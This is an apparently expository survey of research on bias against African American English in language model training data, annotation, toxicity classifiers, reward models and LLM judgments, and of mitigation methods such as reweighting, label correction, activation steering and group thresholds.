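African American English (AAE) makes up a tiny share of the text used to train language models. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 pretraining collections with software that estimates dialect from vocabulary. AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in 11 of the collections, and even less in the twelfth, which keeps only educational text. The true shares may be smaller, because three native speakers of AAE who checked a sample from C4 found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts that the software had classified as AAE. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers'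 names.

Much of the AAE that models are trained on isn't everyday speech. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were probably not written by native speakers. Most of those looked machine-made, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. About 12% of the documents that the software classified as AAE shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators also rated about a quarter of the AAE texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they agreed on this no more often than chance would predict (kappa of −0.02), so that figure is weak evidence.

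Filters then remove some of the little African American English (AAE) in the training data. The developers of C4 discarded every page containing any word from a blocklist originally written to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. According to Dodge and colleagues, this removed 42% of the documents that software classified as AAE and 6.2% of those it classified as white-aligned English, meaning text that resembles tweets from mostly white areas. The researchers could compare the collection with and without the blocklist, so they could show that the blocklist caused the difference. The 42% figure is less certain, because the software often mistakes other text for AAE.

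The blocklist includes "sex", so it also removed pages about medicine, law and same-sex marriage. Only about 31% of the removed documents were on largely sexual topics. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless.

Even so, the blocklist explains little of the scarcity of African American English (AAE) in C4. Without it, AAE would have made up about 0.11% of the dataset instead of 0.07%, because the collected web pages contained very little AAE. Newer filters use models to score a page's quality, language or toxicity. Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 such filters were more likely to remove AAE than standard English, but they compared different documents rather than two versions of the same one, so subject matter may explain part of the difference.

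### How annotators label the same tweet

Developers train moderation classifiers on posts labeled by people who often know nothing about the author. Sap and colleagues examined two widely used sets of tweets, one with about 25,000 and one with about 100,000. They used dialect software to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. That estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller set and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

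These correlations don't show that annotators reacted to dialect. The software recognizes AAE by vocabulary that includes "ass" and the n-word, which some people would call offensive in any tweet. The smaller set also came from a search for terms in a hate speech database, so it contained unusually many slurs.

Sap and colleagues had three groups of crowdworkers rate the same 1,351 tweets to separate the effect of the speaker's dialect from that of the words. Each group gave every tweet five ratings. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third had to consider the author's likely race directly. The table shows how often each group answered yes about the AAE tweets.

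| What the workers knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to say that a tweet could offend someone. Only information about race significantly changed how often they took offense themselves. This is the best evidence here that missing context changes labels, and a platform can act on it by changing its instructions to annotators.

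The experiment doesn't show that the new labels were more accurate. Some of the tweets may have been offensive, and workers who didn't want to seem prejudiced may have excused them. Three-quarters of the workers were white, so the size of the effect might differ in another group. Nearly a third of the ratings were still "offensive" after workers considered the author's race.

### From labels to wrongful flags

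Sap and colleagues next trained a classifier on each set of tweets. The one trained on the larger set wrongly labeled 26.0% of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets. The one trained on the smaller set wrongly labeled 46.3% of AAE tweets and 9.0% of white-aligned tweets offensive. The 46.3% figure is better known, but it probably overstates how often the classifier flagged harmless tweets, because hate speech had its own label in that set and a hateful tweet labeled offensive also counted as an error.

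However, the classifier trained on the smaller set was more accurate overall on AAE tweets, labeling 94.3% of them correctly compared with 87.5% of white-aligned ones. This is probably because most of the AAE tweets carried the offensive label and the classifier applied it freely. It also missed 7.9% of offensive or hateful tweets in white-aligned English, compared with 1.1% of those in AAE.

A classifier can turn a tendency in its training data into a rule. Suppose 1,000 training tweets contain "his ass", and annotators correctly labeled 800 of them as insults. If nothing else in the tweets helps the classifier distinguish them, its best estimate is that each has an 80% chance of being an insult. A platform that flags every tweet with a score above 50% will then flag all 1,000, including the 200 harmless ones. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) makes the same general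 point, that classifiers can learn and amplify a false link between African American English and abuse even when every label is right.

The pattern held on 56 million tweets from outside the training data. The classifier trained on the smaller set gave tweets in AAE an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. Sap and colleagues also used tweets from people who had reported their race in a survey, where the average was 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. Nobody had labeled these tweets, so the comparison assumes that the groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

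Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets. Every classifier predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African American English, so careless annotation by one team can't be the whole explanation. But none of these results separates the effect of biased labels from the effect of an unusual sample of tweets. A direct test would train one classifier on the original labels and another on labels from people who knew the dialect, and compare their wrongful flags. Sap and colleagues measured the change in labels but didn't run this test.

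### Annotators' identities and beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). A classifier trained on their ratings would learn to miss such posts.

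Beliefs were much more weakly related to ratings of AAE. People who scored higher on racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call AAE posts racist (0.09), but no belief or identity in the study significantly predicted whether people found them offensive. In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. These posts could also contain swearing, so the difference may partly reflect views on vulgar language.

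Black and white participants in the first study didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE. Only about 80 participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference, but the result gives little reason to expect that recruiting annotators by race alone would correct the labels. An annotator's gender can affect how they label other kinds of posts. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites a finding that women were more likely than men to label gender-related posts sexist.

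All of these results are correlational, since researchers can't assign people their beliefs. The 2021 study also found that Perspective's scores on anti-Black posts had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it only hints that Perspective had learned one group's judgments.

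### What preference training rewards

A general-purpose model with a policy in its prompt may never have trained on labeled tweets like these. But its preference training often relies on a reward model, a program that scores answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. If the reward model handles AAE badly, the model trained on its scores could too.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then converted the prompts and answers into African American English with software that applies grammar and spelling rules. On the converted text, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. One model scored a refusal higher when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but scored an answer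 that gave a PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also scored answers in standard English higher than the same answers converted to AAE. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, however, nine models scored the AAE versions higher, six scored the standard English versions higher, and two had no clear preference. Some of the large penalty on converted text may therefore come from unnatural wording, since AAE speakers had rated the spelling software's output only moderately natural. But the human-written texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models don't usually score, so neither test shows conclusively whether the models are biased against AAE.

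These experiments show that dialect can change a reward model's choice between two chatbot answers. They don't test whether the effect carries over to a finished model or a moderation decision.

### Praise for the group, penalties for the dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for prejudice against speakers of African American English (AAE). In the main experiment they inserted a tweet into a phrase such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability that the model would continue with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They compared the probabilities for 2,019 AAE tweets with those for the same tweets translated into standard English, and repeated the test with unrelated tweets in each dialect.

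The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with a prompt were all positive, such as "brilliant", when the prompt named African Americans, but all negative when it contained only text in African American English (AAE). Across the models, the associations with AAE resembled the stereotypes of African Americans reported in surveys in the 1930s more than those reported in later surveys.

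The models also decided hypothetical criminal trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. They chose conviction 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standard English. Dialect should not affect the verdict or the sentence, although no court would decide a case this way and the tasks differ from moderation.

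Scarce training data can't fully explain these results. Larger models predicted African American English text better, which suggests that they had learned more about the dialect, yet they showed stronger prejudice against its speakers. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with added errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against nonstandard text accounted for the stereotypes.

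The paper compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, to see what the feedback changed. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favorability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For AAE speakers it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper says human feedback widened the gap between the two kinds of stereotype. The gap did widen, because direct statements about African Americans became more favorable while judgments of AAE speakers showed no clear change. GPT-3.5 was also a later model, so other changes in training may have contributed.

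Hofmann and colleagues argue that the prejudice came from web text, including parodies of African American English, and that it survived because developers look for open racism and remove it. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it by changing the training data.

Newer models still respond differently to a dialect than to a stated identity. Törnberg's 2026 audit found far larger penalties for dialect than for names. Haq and Saldías found that two recent open models almost never refused requests in African American English, and that they answered these requests less cautiously and more negatively on subjects such as politics and religion.

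*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 real AAE tweets and their standard English translations. All six favored standard English continuations, even for tweets that began in AAE. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them favored "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The researchers also had the models label each text as positive, negative or neutral. The label differed between the two versions for 15% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model. Imperfect translations could cause some of these differences, but for Gemma 3 the rate fell only from 15% to 13% when the researchers kept just the tweets that had survived a translation check. The labels could change in either direction, but a moderation system that misreads a writer's mood could also mistake a joke for a threat.

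### Wording in place of intent

A moderation model that receives "I saw his ass yesterday" has no direct information about what the speaker meant, so it has to estimate intent from the wording and from what accompanied similar wording in its training data. If "ass" mostly appeared in insults, the word makes the model more likely to treat the sentence as an insult. A better model also uses the rest of the sentence, which contains no insult. Perspective's toxicity score of 0.95 suggests that the word outweighed everything else, though the 2019 version was much simpler than a current language model.

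Training examples seem to determine which harmless uses of offensive words a model recognizes. The four systems in the original HateCheck study were almost always right about harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", but their accuracy on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs was only about 18% to 40%. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* offers a plausible explanation: the systems had seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but few friendly uses of slurs, and hadn't learned a general rule for separating a word from its purpose.

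The same paper tested five open systems, including two recent models built for moderation, in 11 languages. It measured how well each system ranked hateful texts above harmless ones that looked similar. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. Two of the paper's three authors work for Tuteliq, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. The result shows that these systems often fail to separate the two kinds of text, but it doesn't show which features caused the errors.

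Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of African American English one at a time, including "finna" for "about to", "ain't" as a general negative, and leaving out "is". Each strengthened the models' negative stereotypes, and texts with more of these features had a larger effect. None of the eight is an insult, so the models were associating grammar with the speaker's character. In the 2026 study of open models, double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest preference for standard English.

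### Vague rules, missing context and real disagreement

A vague policy can also lead to wrongful flags. If it bans "offensive" posts without defining the word, annotators and models have to decide what it means. That leaves more room for stereotypes, but the vagueness doesn't explain why the errors fall more heavily on one dialect. In the 2019 experiment, all three groups of workers answered the same vague questions, and their answers still changed when they learned about the speaker. According to the 2021 study, researchers have also found bias against AAE in datasets whose annotators had detailed definitions. A clearer policy may help, but these results suggest that it won't be enough.

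Missing context explains moderation errors on slurs better than it explains errors on grammar. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.90 to a friendly African American English (AAE) greeting containing the n-word, and the same greeting could be an insult from an outsider. But "I saw his ass yesterday" doesn't become an attack when someone else says it. A system that flags it has misunderstood the phrase, and correcting that mistake should not require knowing the author's race.

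People also disagree sincerely about what is offensive. In the 2019 experiment, agreement between workers (kappa) was only 0.30 on whether a tweet offended them and 0.48 on whether it could offend someone. In the 2021 study, people with more traditional values found swearing more offensive even in posts that weren't in AAE (a correlation of 0.25). Someone can therefore object to "his ass" without being prejudiced against the people who say it.

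This disagreement can still produce unequal treatment if a dataset keeps only the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of possible annotators consider a phrase offensive. Most members of a random panel of five will label it offensive about 68% of the time, and the classifier's training data won't show how many people disagreed. People whose dialect uses the phrase routinely will then lose far more posts than people who rarely say it. But disagreement over swearing can't explain why models rate someone less favorably for leaving out "is".

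## Reducing bias in moderation

Developers can try to reduce bias by changing the training data, the training procedure, the model's internal activity, the prompt, or the rule that turns a score into a decision. Any of these changes may reduce wrongful flags just by making the system flag less content overall. In that case, more attacks stay up, often against the people the change was meant to help.

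### Better judgment or less flagging

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 permitted posts and 200 violations, all in African American English (AAE), and a developer tries two remedies.

| | Before | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted posts wrongly flagged | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Violations caught | 160 | 140 | 160 |
| Violations missed | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Both remedies halve the wrongful flags. Remedy B makes the system better at telling permitted posts from violations, but Remedy A misses 20 more violations, so it may only make the system more lenient. F1 rises in both cases, so a higher F1 doesn't show that a system has become better at telling the two kinds of post apart.

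The developer can check remedy A by raising the old system's threshold until it also flags 50 permitted posts. If the old system then catches 140 violations, the remedy has done no more than a new threshold would. The developer should repeat this comparison for each group, because a gain for one group can hide a loss for another.

### Rebalancing the examples

To stop classifiers from treating words such as "gay" as a sign of abuse, Dixon and colleagues proposed adding harmless comments that mention the affected groups to the training data. A developer with no extra comments can give more weight to the harmless comments about those groups that are already in the data.

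Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested the second approach on DistilBERT, a small older language model, with 160,000 comments from news sites. Each comment's weight was:

w = N ÷ (G × n)

N is the number of comments, G is the number of groups, and n is the number of comments in the comment's group. Toxic and harmless comments about the same people count as separate groups. With 160,000 comments in 20 groups, a comment from a group of 400 would get a weight of 20, and one from a group of 120,000 would get 0.07.

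The table shows how often the classifier ranked a pair of comments in the wrong order, before and after reweighting. Each pair contains one comment that mentions the group and one that mentions no group.

| Group mentioned | Harmless comment about the group scored above a toxic one | Toxic comment about the group scored below a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 12.0% → 6.0% | 4.6% → 14.8% |
| Men | 13.5% → 7.5% | 3.6% → 14.3% |
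| Christians | 8.8% → 2.8% | 4.9% → 16.9% |
| White people | 22.0% → 11.6% | 5.2% → 17.0% |

After reweighting, the classifier was less likely to mistake harmless comments about each group for toxic ones, but more likely to miss toxic comments about that group. It was no better at separating toxic from harmless comments within a group, and no worse. Reweighting had mostly moved all comments about a group down the toxicity ranking, as in remedy A.

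Reweighting also raised the share of harmless comments mentioning white people that the classifier scored above 0.9, from 0.5% to 10.4%. The score for "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" rose from 0.68 to 0.99. A site that removes only comments with very high scores would therefore have wrongly removed more of these comments after reweighting. The test set had only 276 comments about white people, so the exact rate is uncertain.

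Another way to rebalance training data is to copy each sentence and swap in the names of other groups. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found a similar tradeoff with this method, which made classifiers fairer on harmless text but worsened their performance on toxic text.

### Why removing one correlation is not enough

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried to remove dialect bias from a classifier without changing any labels. They used 86,000 labeled tweets and RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model.

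One method trains two models together. The first gets only an estimate of a tweet's dialect, and the second gets the whole tweet. Because the first already captures what dialect alone can predict, training pushes the second to rely on other clues. The developer then discards the first model. Another method keeps only the third of the training tweets that are hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that easy tweets teach it shortcuts.

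The researchers also tried changing the labels. The table compares all three approaches on harmless tweets in AAE and on 12,000 tweets by users who had reported their race.

| Method | Harmless AAE tweets wrongly flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Two models trained together | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
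| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Keeping only the hardest tweets in the training data weakened the correlation between African American English (AAE) and the "toxic" label from 0.41 to 0.29, and wrongful flags on AAE tweets fell. The classifier flagged fewer tweets by both Black and white authors, but the gap between the two groups' rates barely changed, from 5.4 percentage points to 5.3, and the ratio between them rose slightly.

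A classifier trained to rely less on one cue can still learn the same pattern from others. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model to rely less on swear words, the share of harmless tweets containing them that it wrongly flagged fell from 65% to 44%. However, the share of harmless mentions of minority groups that it wrongly flagged rose from 10% to 14%, and F1 on the whole test set fell from 0.92 to 0.86. Training of this kind also doesn't correct biased labels.

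Later results are also mixed. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), debiased training reduced racial bias in half of the cases tested on one dataset and gender bias in 46%. Iftimie and Zinn concluded in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2020) that success in reducing bias against African American English depended heavily on how developers had built the training set.

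### Correcting the labels

Changing the labels reduced the gap between Black and white authors more than any other method in the 2021 study, to 3.7 points. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in English more typical of white users. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label. This affected 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets originally labeled toxic, or 12%.

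It is hard to determine how many more violations the classifier missed as a result. F1 fell by less than one point, but the test used the old labels, whose accuracy was in doubt. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the label changes and agreed with 84% on average. If that rate held for all 954, about 150 of the changes were mistakes, and each would have trained the classifier to accept a toxic tweet.

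Zhou and colleagues warned against using GPT-3 this way in a real product, partly because it had probably learned from little AAE. They recommended having AAE speakers label the tweets but didn't test this. Trying it is a reasonable next step, since just telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect makes them less likely to call it offensive. A platform could ask several speakers to apply its written policy to a sample of posts that includes real attacks, then retrain its model on their labels. It could then test the model on posts labeled by other speakers, counting both the harmless posts it flags and the attacks it misses. Without real attacks in the sample, the platform couldn't tell whether the new labels were more accurate or only more lenient.

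### Penalizing gaps during training

A developer can also make unequal treatment costly during training. Training normally reduces a measure of error called the loss, and the developer adds a penalty to it:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × |FPR_A − FPR_B|

FPR is each group's wrongful-flag rate, and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to close the gap. In practice, developers penalize a gap in average scores, because a count of flags doesn't change smoothly enough for training. This method needs group labels for the training posts but not for the posts the finished system classifies.

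If a model is penalized only for the gap in wrongful flags between two groups, it can close that gap by lowering its scores for every post in one group, including attacks, or by wrongly flagging more posts in the other. A second penalty on the gap in missed violations makes this less likely. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) found that corrections during training gave a better balance of fairness and performance than corrections to the output. But a platform that rents a model from another company often can't retrain it.

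Surana tested a related method, Group DRO, which keeps increasing the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. It improved the rankings of harmless comments and worsened those of toxic comments, though usually less than reweighting did. With ordinary training, setting aside the 30% of comments the classifier was least confident about cut the error rate on the rest from 5.4% to 0.8%, but with Group DRO, setting comments aside didn't reduce the error rate at all. A platform that used Group DRO would therefore lose much of the benefit of sending uncertain posts to human moderators.

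### Steering the model's internal activity

Activation steering changes a model's behavior without retraining it. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. If a model treats two dialects differently, its hidden states for them should differ in a consistent direction. A developer can estimate that direction and add it to the hidden states while the model runs.

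*Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) used a simple version on GPT-2 large, an early language model, by subtracting the average state for biased sentences from the average for neutral ones. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the July 2026 study of six open models, applied the idea to dialect. The direction at each layer is:

v = average of (h_AAE − h_SAE), scaled to length 1

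Here h_AAE and h_SAE are the hidden states for an AAE tweet and its standard English translation, and the average covers 7,000 pairs. While the model runs, each chosen layer's state h becomes:

h′ = h + β × w × v

β is the overall strength, and w is the layer's share of it. To choose the layers, the researchers added noise to the AAE words in a tweet, then restored one layer's original state at a time. They picked the four layers whose restoration did most to make the model continue AAE text in AAE.

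They then tested the steered models on 2,000 new pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE continuation for text that began in AAE, and how often it gave both versions of a tweet the same label (positive, negative or neutral).

| Model | Chose the AAE continuation | Same label for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39% → 58% | 74% → 86% |
| Phi-3 | 33% → 57% | 73% → 77% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 30% → 50% | 79% → 86% |
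| Gemma 3 | 43% → 61% | 80% → 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 44% → 66% | 55% → 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% → 65% | 51% → 65% |

On both measures, steering did better than prompting and a light form of retraining. Its side effects on standard English were mostly small, although Phi-3's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 19%. After steering, every model still gave different labels to the two versions of at least 14% of tweets.

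*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* doesn't estimate wrongful flags or missed violations. Its continuation task has little to do with moderation. Its sentiment task is closer, because the model sorts posts into a few categories, but it included no policy or violations. It measured whether the two labels matched, so a model that called every tweet neutral would have scored 100%. Before using the steering method, a platform would have to test the steered and unsteered models on labeled AAE posts, including real threats and insults. It would also need access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell models through an API generally don't provide.

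### Adding exceptions to the policy

Prompts are easier to change. A full written policy usually works better than a short definition, as the tests on Bluesky posts found, but policies rarely cover every recurring hard case. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, developed a method called LEDGER that adds about ten rules to a policy without changing the policy itself:

1. The moderation model judges a few hundred labeled posts using the policy alone.
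2. A stronger model studies the errors and writes rules, each with a condition under which it doesn't apply.
3. The moderation model judges the posts again. For each type of violation, it checks the exceptions before the rules for flagging, and it cites the rule it used.
4. The developer's software counts the errors each rule fixed and the correct decisions it broke. It keeps reliable rules, has the stronger model revise weak ones, and deletes unused ones.

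In the main test, Gemini 4 Argon wrote the rules and the much cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite applied them to 500 posts from HateXplain, a dataset of Twitter and Gab posts. The table covers posts that mention a group but aren't hate speech, according to the dataset's labels.

| Group mentioned | Posts | Wrongly called hate speech, policy only | With added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| African people | 23 | 14 | 8 |
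| Muslims | 19 | 11 | 4 |
| Gay people | 29 | 9 | 0 |
| Jewish people | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Women | 29 | 4 | 0 |
| Any of eight groups | 137 | 56 | 23 |

This is a large drop, and the same rules also reduced wrongful hate speech labels from two models that were not used to write them. F1 for hate speech rose from 0.72 to 0.77, but F1 alone doesn't show how many hateful posts the model missed. It could have caught only 73% of the 155 hateful posts in the test and still scored 0.77. Across all three labels (hateful, offensive and normal), the rules corrected 79 wrong decisions and made 37 correct ones wrong.

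The original prompt had mostly missed implied stereotypes in a second dataset, Social Bias Frames, so the new rules made the model flag more posts. Accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, but of 27 posts that mentioned tracked groups, the model wrongly labeled 5 as hate speech, up from 2. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but the increase is consistent with the method, which picks the set of rules with the best overall score and doesn't penalize a rise of up to 10 percentage points in wrongful flags on these groups. A developer who wants less bias should set that tolerance to zero and check every group separately.

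A prompt can also describe the speaker and the setting, with mixed results so far. Telling older models that an author belonged to the targeted group helped little, and longer instructions about reclaimed slurs helped some models and hurt others. An attacker can also easily claim in a profile to belong to the group. Earlier messages in a conversation are harder to fake, and using them doesn't require the platform to record anyone's race. They may help a model distinguish a joke between friends from abuse of a stranger.

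### Supplying the community's own explanations

Retrieval can give a model knowledge missing from both its training and the moderation policy. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval system with members of Bangladesh's largest religious minority, Hindus, and its largest Indigenous minority, the Chakma. Over about a month in private online groups, 22 members of these communities shared posts they found insensitive and explained why. This produced 132 examples, 53 about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma. When a user submits a text, the system finds the two closest passages in this collection and gives them to GPT-4, which writes feedback in Bengali.

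One post told people who wanted the army out of the hills, where many Chakma live, that they didn't know what they were talking about. GPT-4 found nothing insensitive in the post on its own, but with retrieval it called the post dismissive and suggested a more respectful wording. An expert from the Indigenous community preferred the answer produced with retrieval. Neither version flagged the vulgar abuse of Indigenous women in another post, although GPT-4 did flag a derogatory word for ethnic minorities in it.

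Mod-Guide is a promising way to include local knowledge, but the evidence that it improves decisions is limited. Two experts reviewed ten randomly selected posts, and 15 users chose the feedback they found most useful. The test posts came from the same collection that the system searched, so it could retrieve the community's explanation of the post it was judging, which would make the test easier than judging new posts.

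The evaluation also contained no set of acceptable posts, so it can't show how often retrieval causes wrongful flags. Such flags are a real risk because the collection contains only examples of insensitive speech. A Muslim user's post explaining Islam's ban on idol worship might resemble one mocking Hindu worship, and a post about the army is also part of a political debate. Mod-Guide offers advice rather than removing posts, which makes such mistakes less harmful. A platform that wanted to automate removals should ask the same communities for examples of criticism they consider acceptable.

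### Political personas

Mod-Guide also assigned GPT-4 roles such as teacher, judge or protector of minorities. A role can change which mistakes a model makes without much effect on its accuracy. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle et al., 2025) tested this with six open models, three of which also process images. Each model answered a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented personas. For each model, the researchers then chose 400 personas with extreme results and had the model play each one while classifying hateful and harmless content.

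Personas changed average accuracy by no more than about one percentage point in five of the models. The exception was a small image model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy fell from 64% to 57%. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's results on 10,000 texts under two opposite kinds of persona. The last two rows are estimates calculated from its precision, recall and flag rate.

| | Authoritarian right | Libertarian left |
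|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| Texts flagged | 3,150 | 3,670 |
| Hateful texts missed | 570 | 360 |
| Harmless texts wrongly flagged | 1,540 | 1,850 |

The left-wing personas missed about 210 fewer hateful texts but wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless ones. These changes largely cancel out in the accuracy figure.

The researchers also tested the text models on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all labeled hateful. With left-wing personas, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 70% of attacks on liberals and 63% of attacks on right-wingers. With right-wing personas, it flagged 51% of attacks on liberals and 76% of attacks on right-wingers. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not show this partisan pattern, and flagged more attacks with left-wing personas regardless of the target.

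The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) says that models given political personas judge criticism of their own side more harshly. The experiment doesn't establish that, because all the political posts it used were hateful rather than ordinary criticism. It also used extreme personas, so it doesn't show that a model with a neutral prompt is partisan. Still, the results give platforms a good reason to leave political identities out of moderation prompts, and to test whether any other role makes the model flag harmless posts or miss harmful ones.

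### Separate thresholds for groups

Finally, a platform can adjust the score threshold for flagging posts, though this doesn't make the scores more accurate. Suppose a threshold of 0.7 for all posts wrongly flags 6% of permitted posts in African American English (AAE) and 3% of other permitted posts. Raising the threshold for AAE posts to 0.8 might lower their wrongful flag rate to 3%, but it might also reduce the share of violations caught among them from 85% to 75%. If 200 of 10,000 AAE posts were violations, the platform would make 294 fewer wrongful flags and miss 20 more violations.

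Surana chose a separate threshold for comments about each group, but this barely helped. The error rate for comments that mentioned white people was 19.9 percentage points higher than for comments that mentioned no group, and the new threshold reduced this gap only to 19.7. For comments about Muslims, the gap grew from 9.3 points to 11.2. Separate thresholds work best when a system scores all of a group's posts slightly too high. Here, most harmless comments had low scores and a few had very high ones, so no threshold could separate those few from real abuse.

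Thresholds based on the author's identity also raise legal problems. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. That rule reflects a broader suspicion of explicit racial adjustments, though it doesn't cover social media posts. In the European Union, data protection law restricts the processing of data that reveals someone's racial or ethnic origin, so a platform could face legal trouble just for sorting its users by race or ethnicity.

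The objection in principle to setting different removal thresholds for different groups is that two people could post the same words and only one would lose the post, because of who they are. The platform would also have to ask users about their identities or guess, and it would sometimes guess wrong. A higher threshold for a group's posts could leave that group less protected if many of the attacks on its members come from people who write in the same dialect.

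Defenders of separate thresholds reply that a single threshold also distributes errors unequally. In the example above, one rule for everyone makes harmless AAE posts twice as likely to be flagged, and the platform knows this when it chooses the threshold. A single threshold also isn't the same standard for everyone if the same score corresponds to different rates of toxicity for different groups. In Surana's ordinary classifier, scores differed from the actual rate of toxicity by about 1 percentage point on average for comments that mentioned no group, but by about 9 points for comments about Black people and 14 for comments about Jewish people.

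This reply convincingly criticizes the single threshold, but it doesn't show that sorting users by race is the best alternative. A platform can instead correct the scores or set different thresholds for different kinds of text, such as posts that contain a commonly reclaimed slur. The same words would then get the same treatment whoever wrote them, and the platform wouldn't need to record anyone's identity. However, people outside the group who use the slur as an attack would also be treated more leniently.

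## Setting thresholds, human review and appeals

A moderation model can estimate how likely a post is to break a rule, but someone at the platform has to decide how high that likelihood must be to justify action. This threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Let p be the probability that a post is a violation, W the cost of a wrongful flag and M the cost of a missed violation. If the platform removes the post, its expected cost is (1 − p) × W, because the post is permitted with probability 1 − p. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is p × M. Removal is therefore better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to:

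p > W ÷ (W + M)

If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold for removal is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Removing 100 posts that each have an 80% chance of being violations would produce about 20 wrongful removals, which are as bad as 80 missed violations. Leaving them all up would produce about 80 missed violations, so the two choices are equally bad at the threshold.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two kinds of error, so neither harm needs an absolute value. The ratio should vary with the rule and the action. If missing a credible death threat is four times as bad as removing a harmless post, the threshold for threats falls to 0.2. Suspending an account usually harms its owner more than removing one post, so it needs a higher threshold, while a warning label can have a lower one. The formula can't determine what the ratio should be, and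 authors and targets may reasonably disagree about it because a wrongful removal harms the author while a missed attack harms the target.

### Why the scores have to be calibrated

The rule works only if about 80% of the posts with a score of 0.8 are violations. If only half of them are, removing 100 such posts causes 200 units of harm through 50 wrongful removals, while leaving them up would have caused 50 units.

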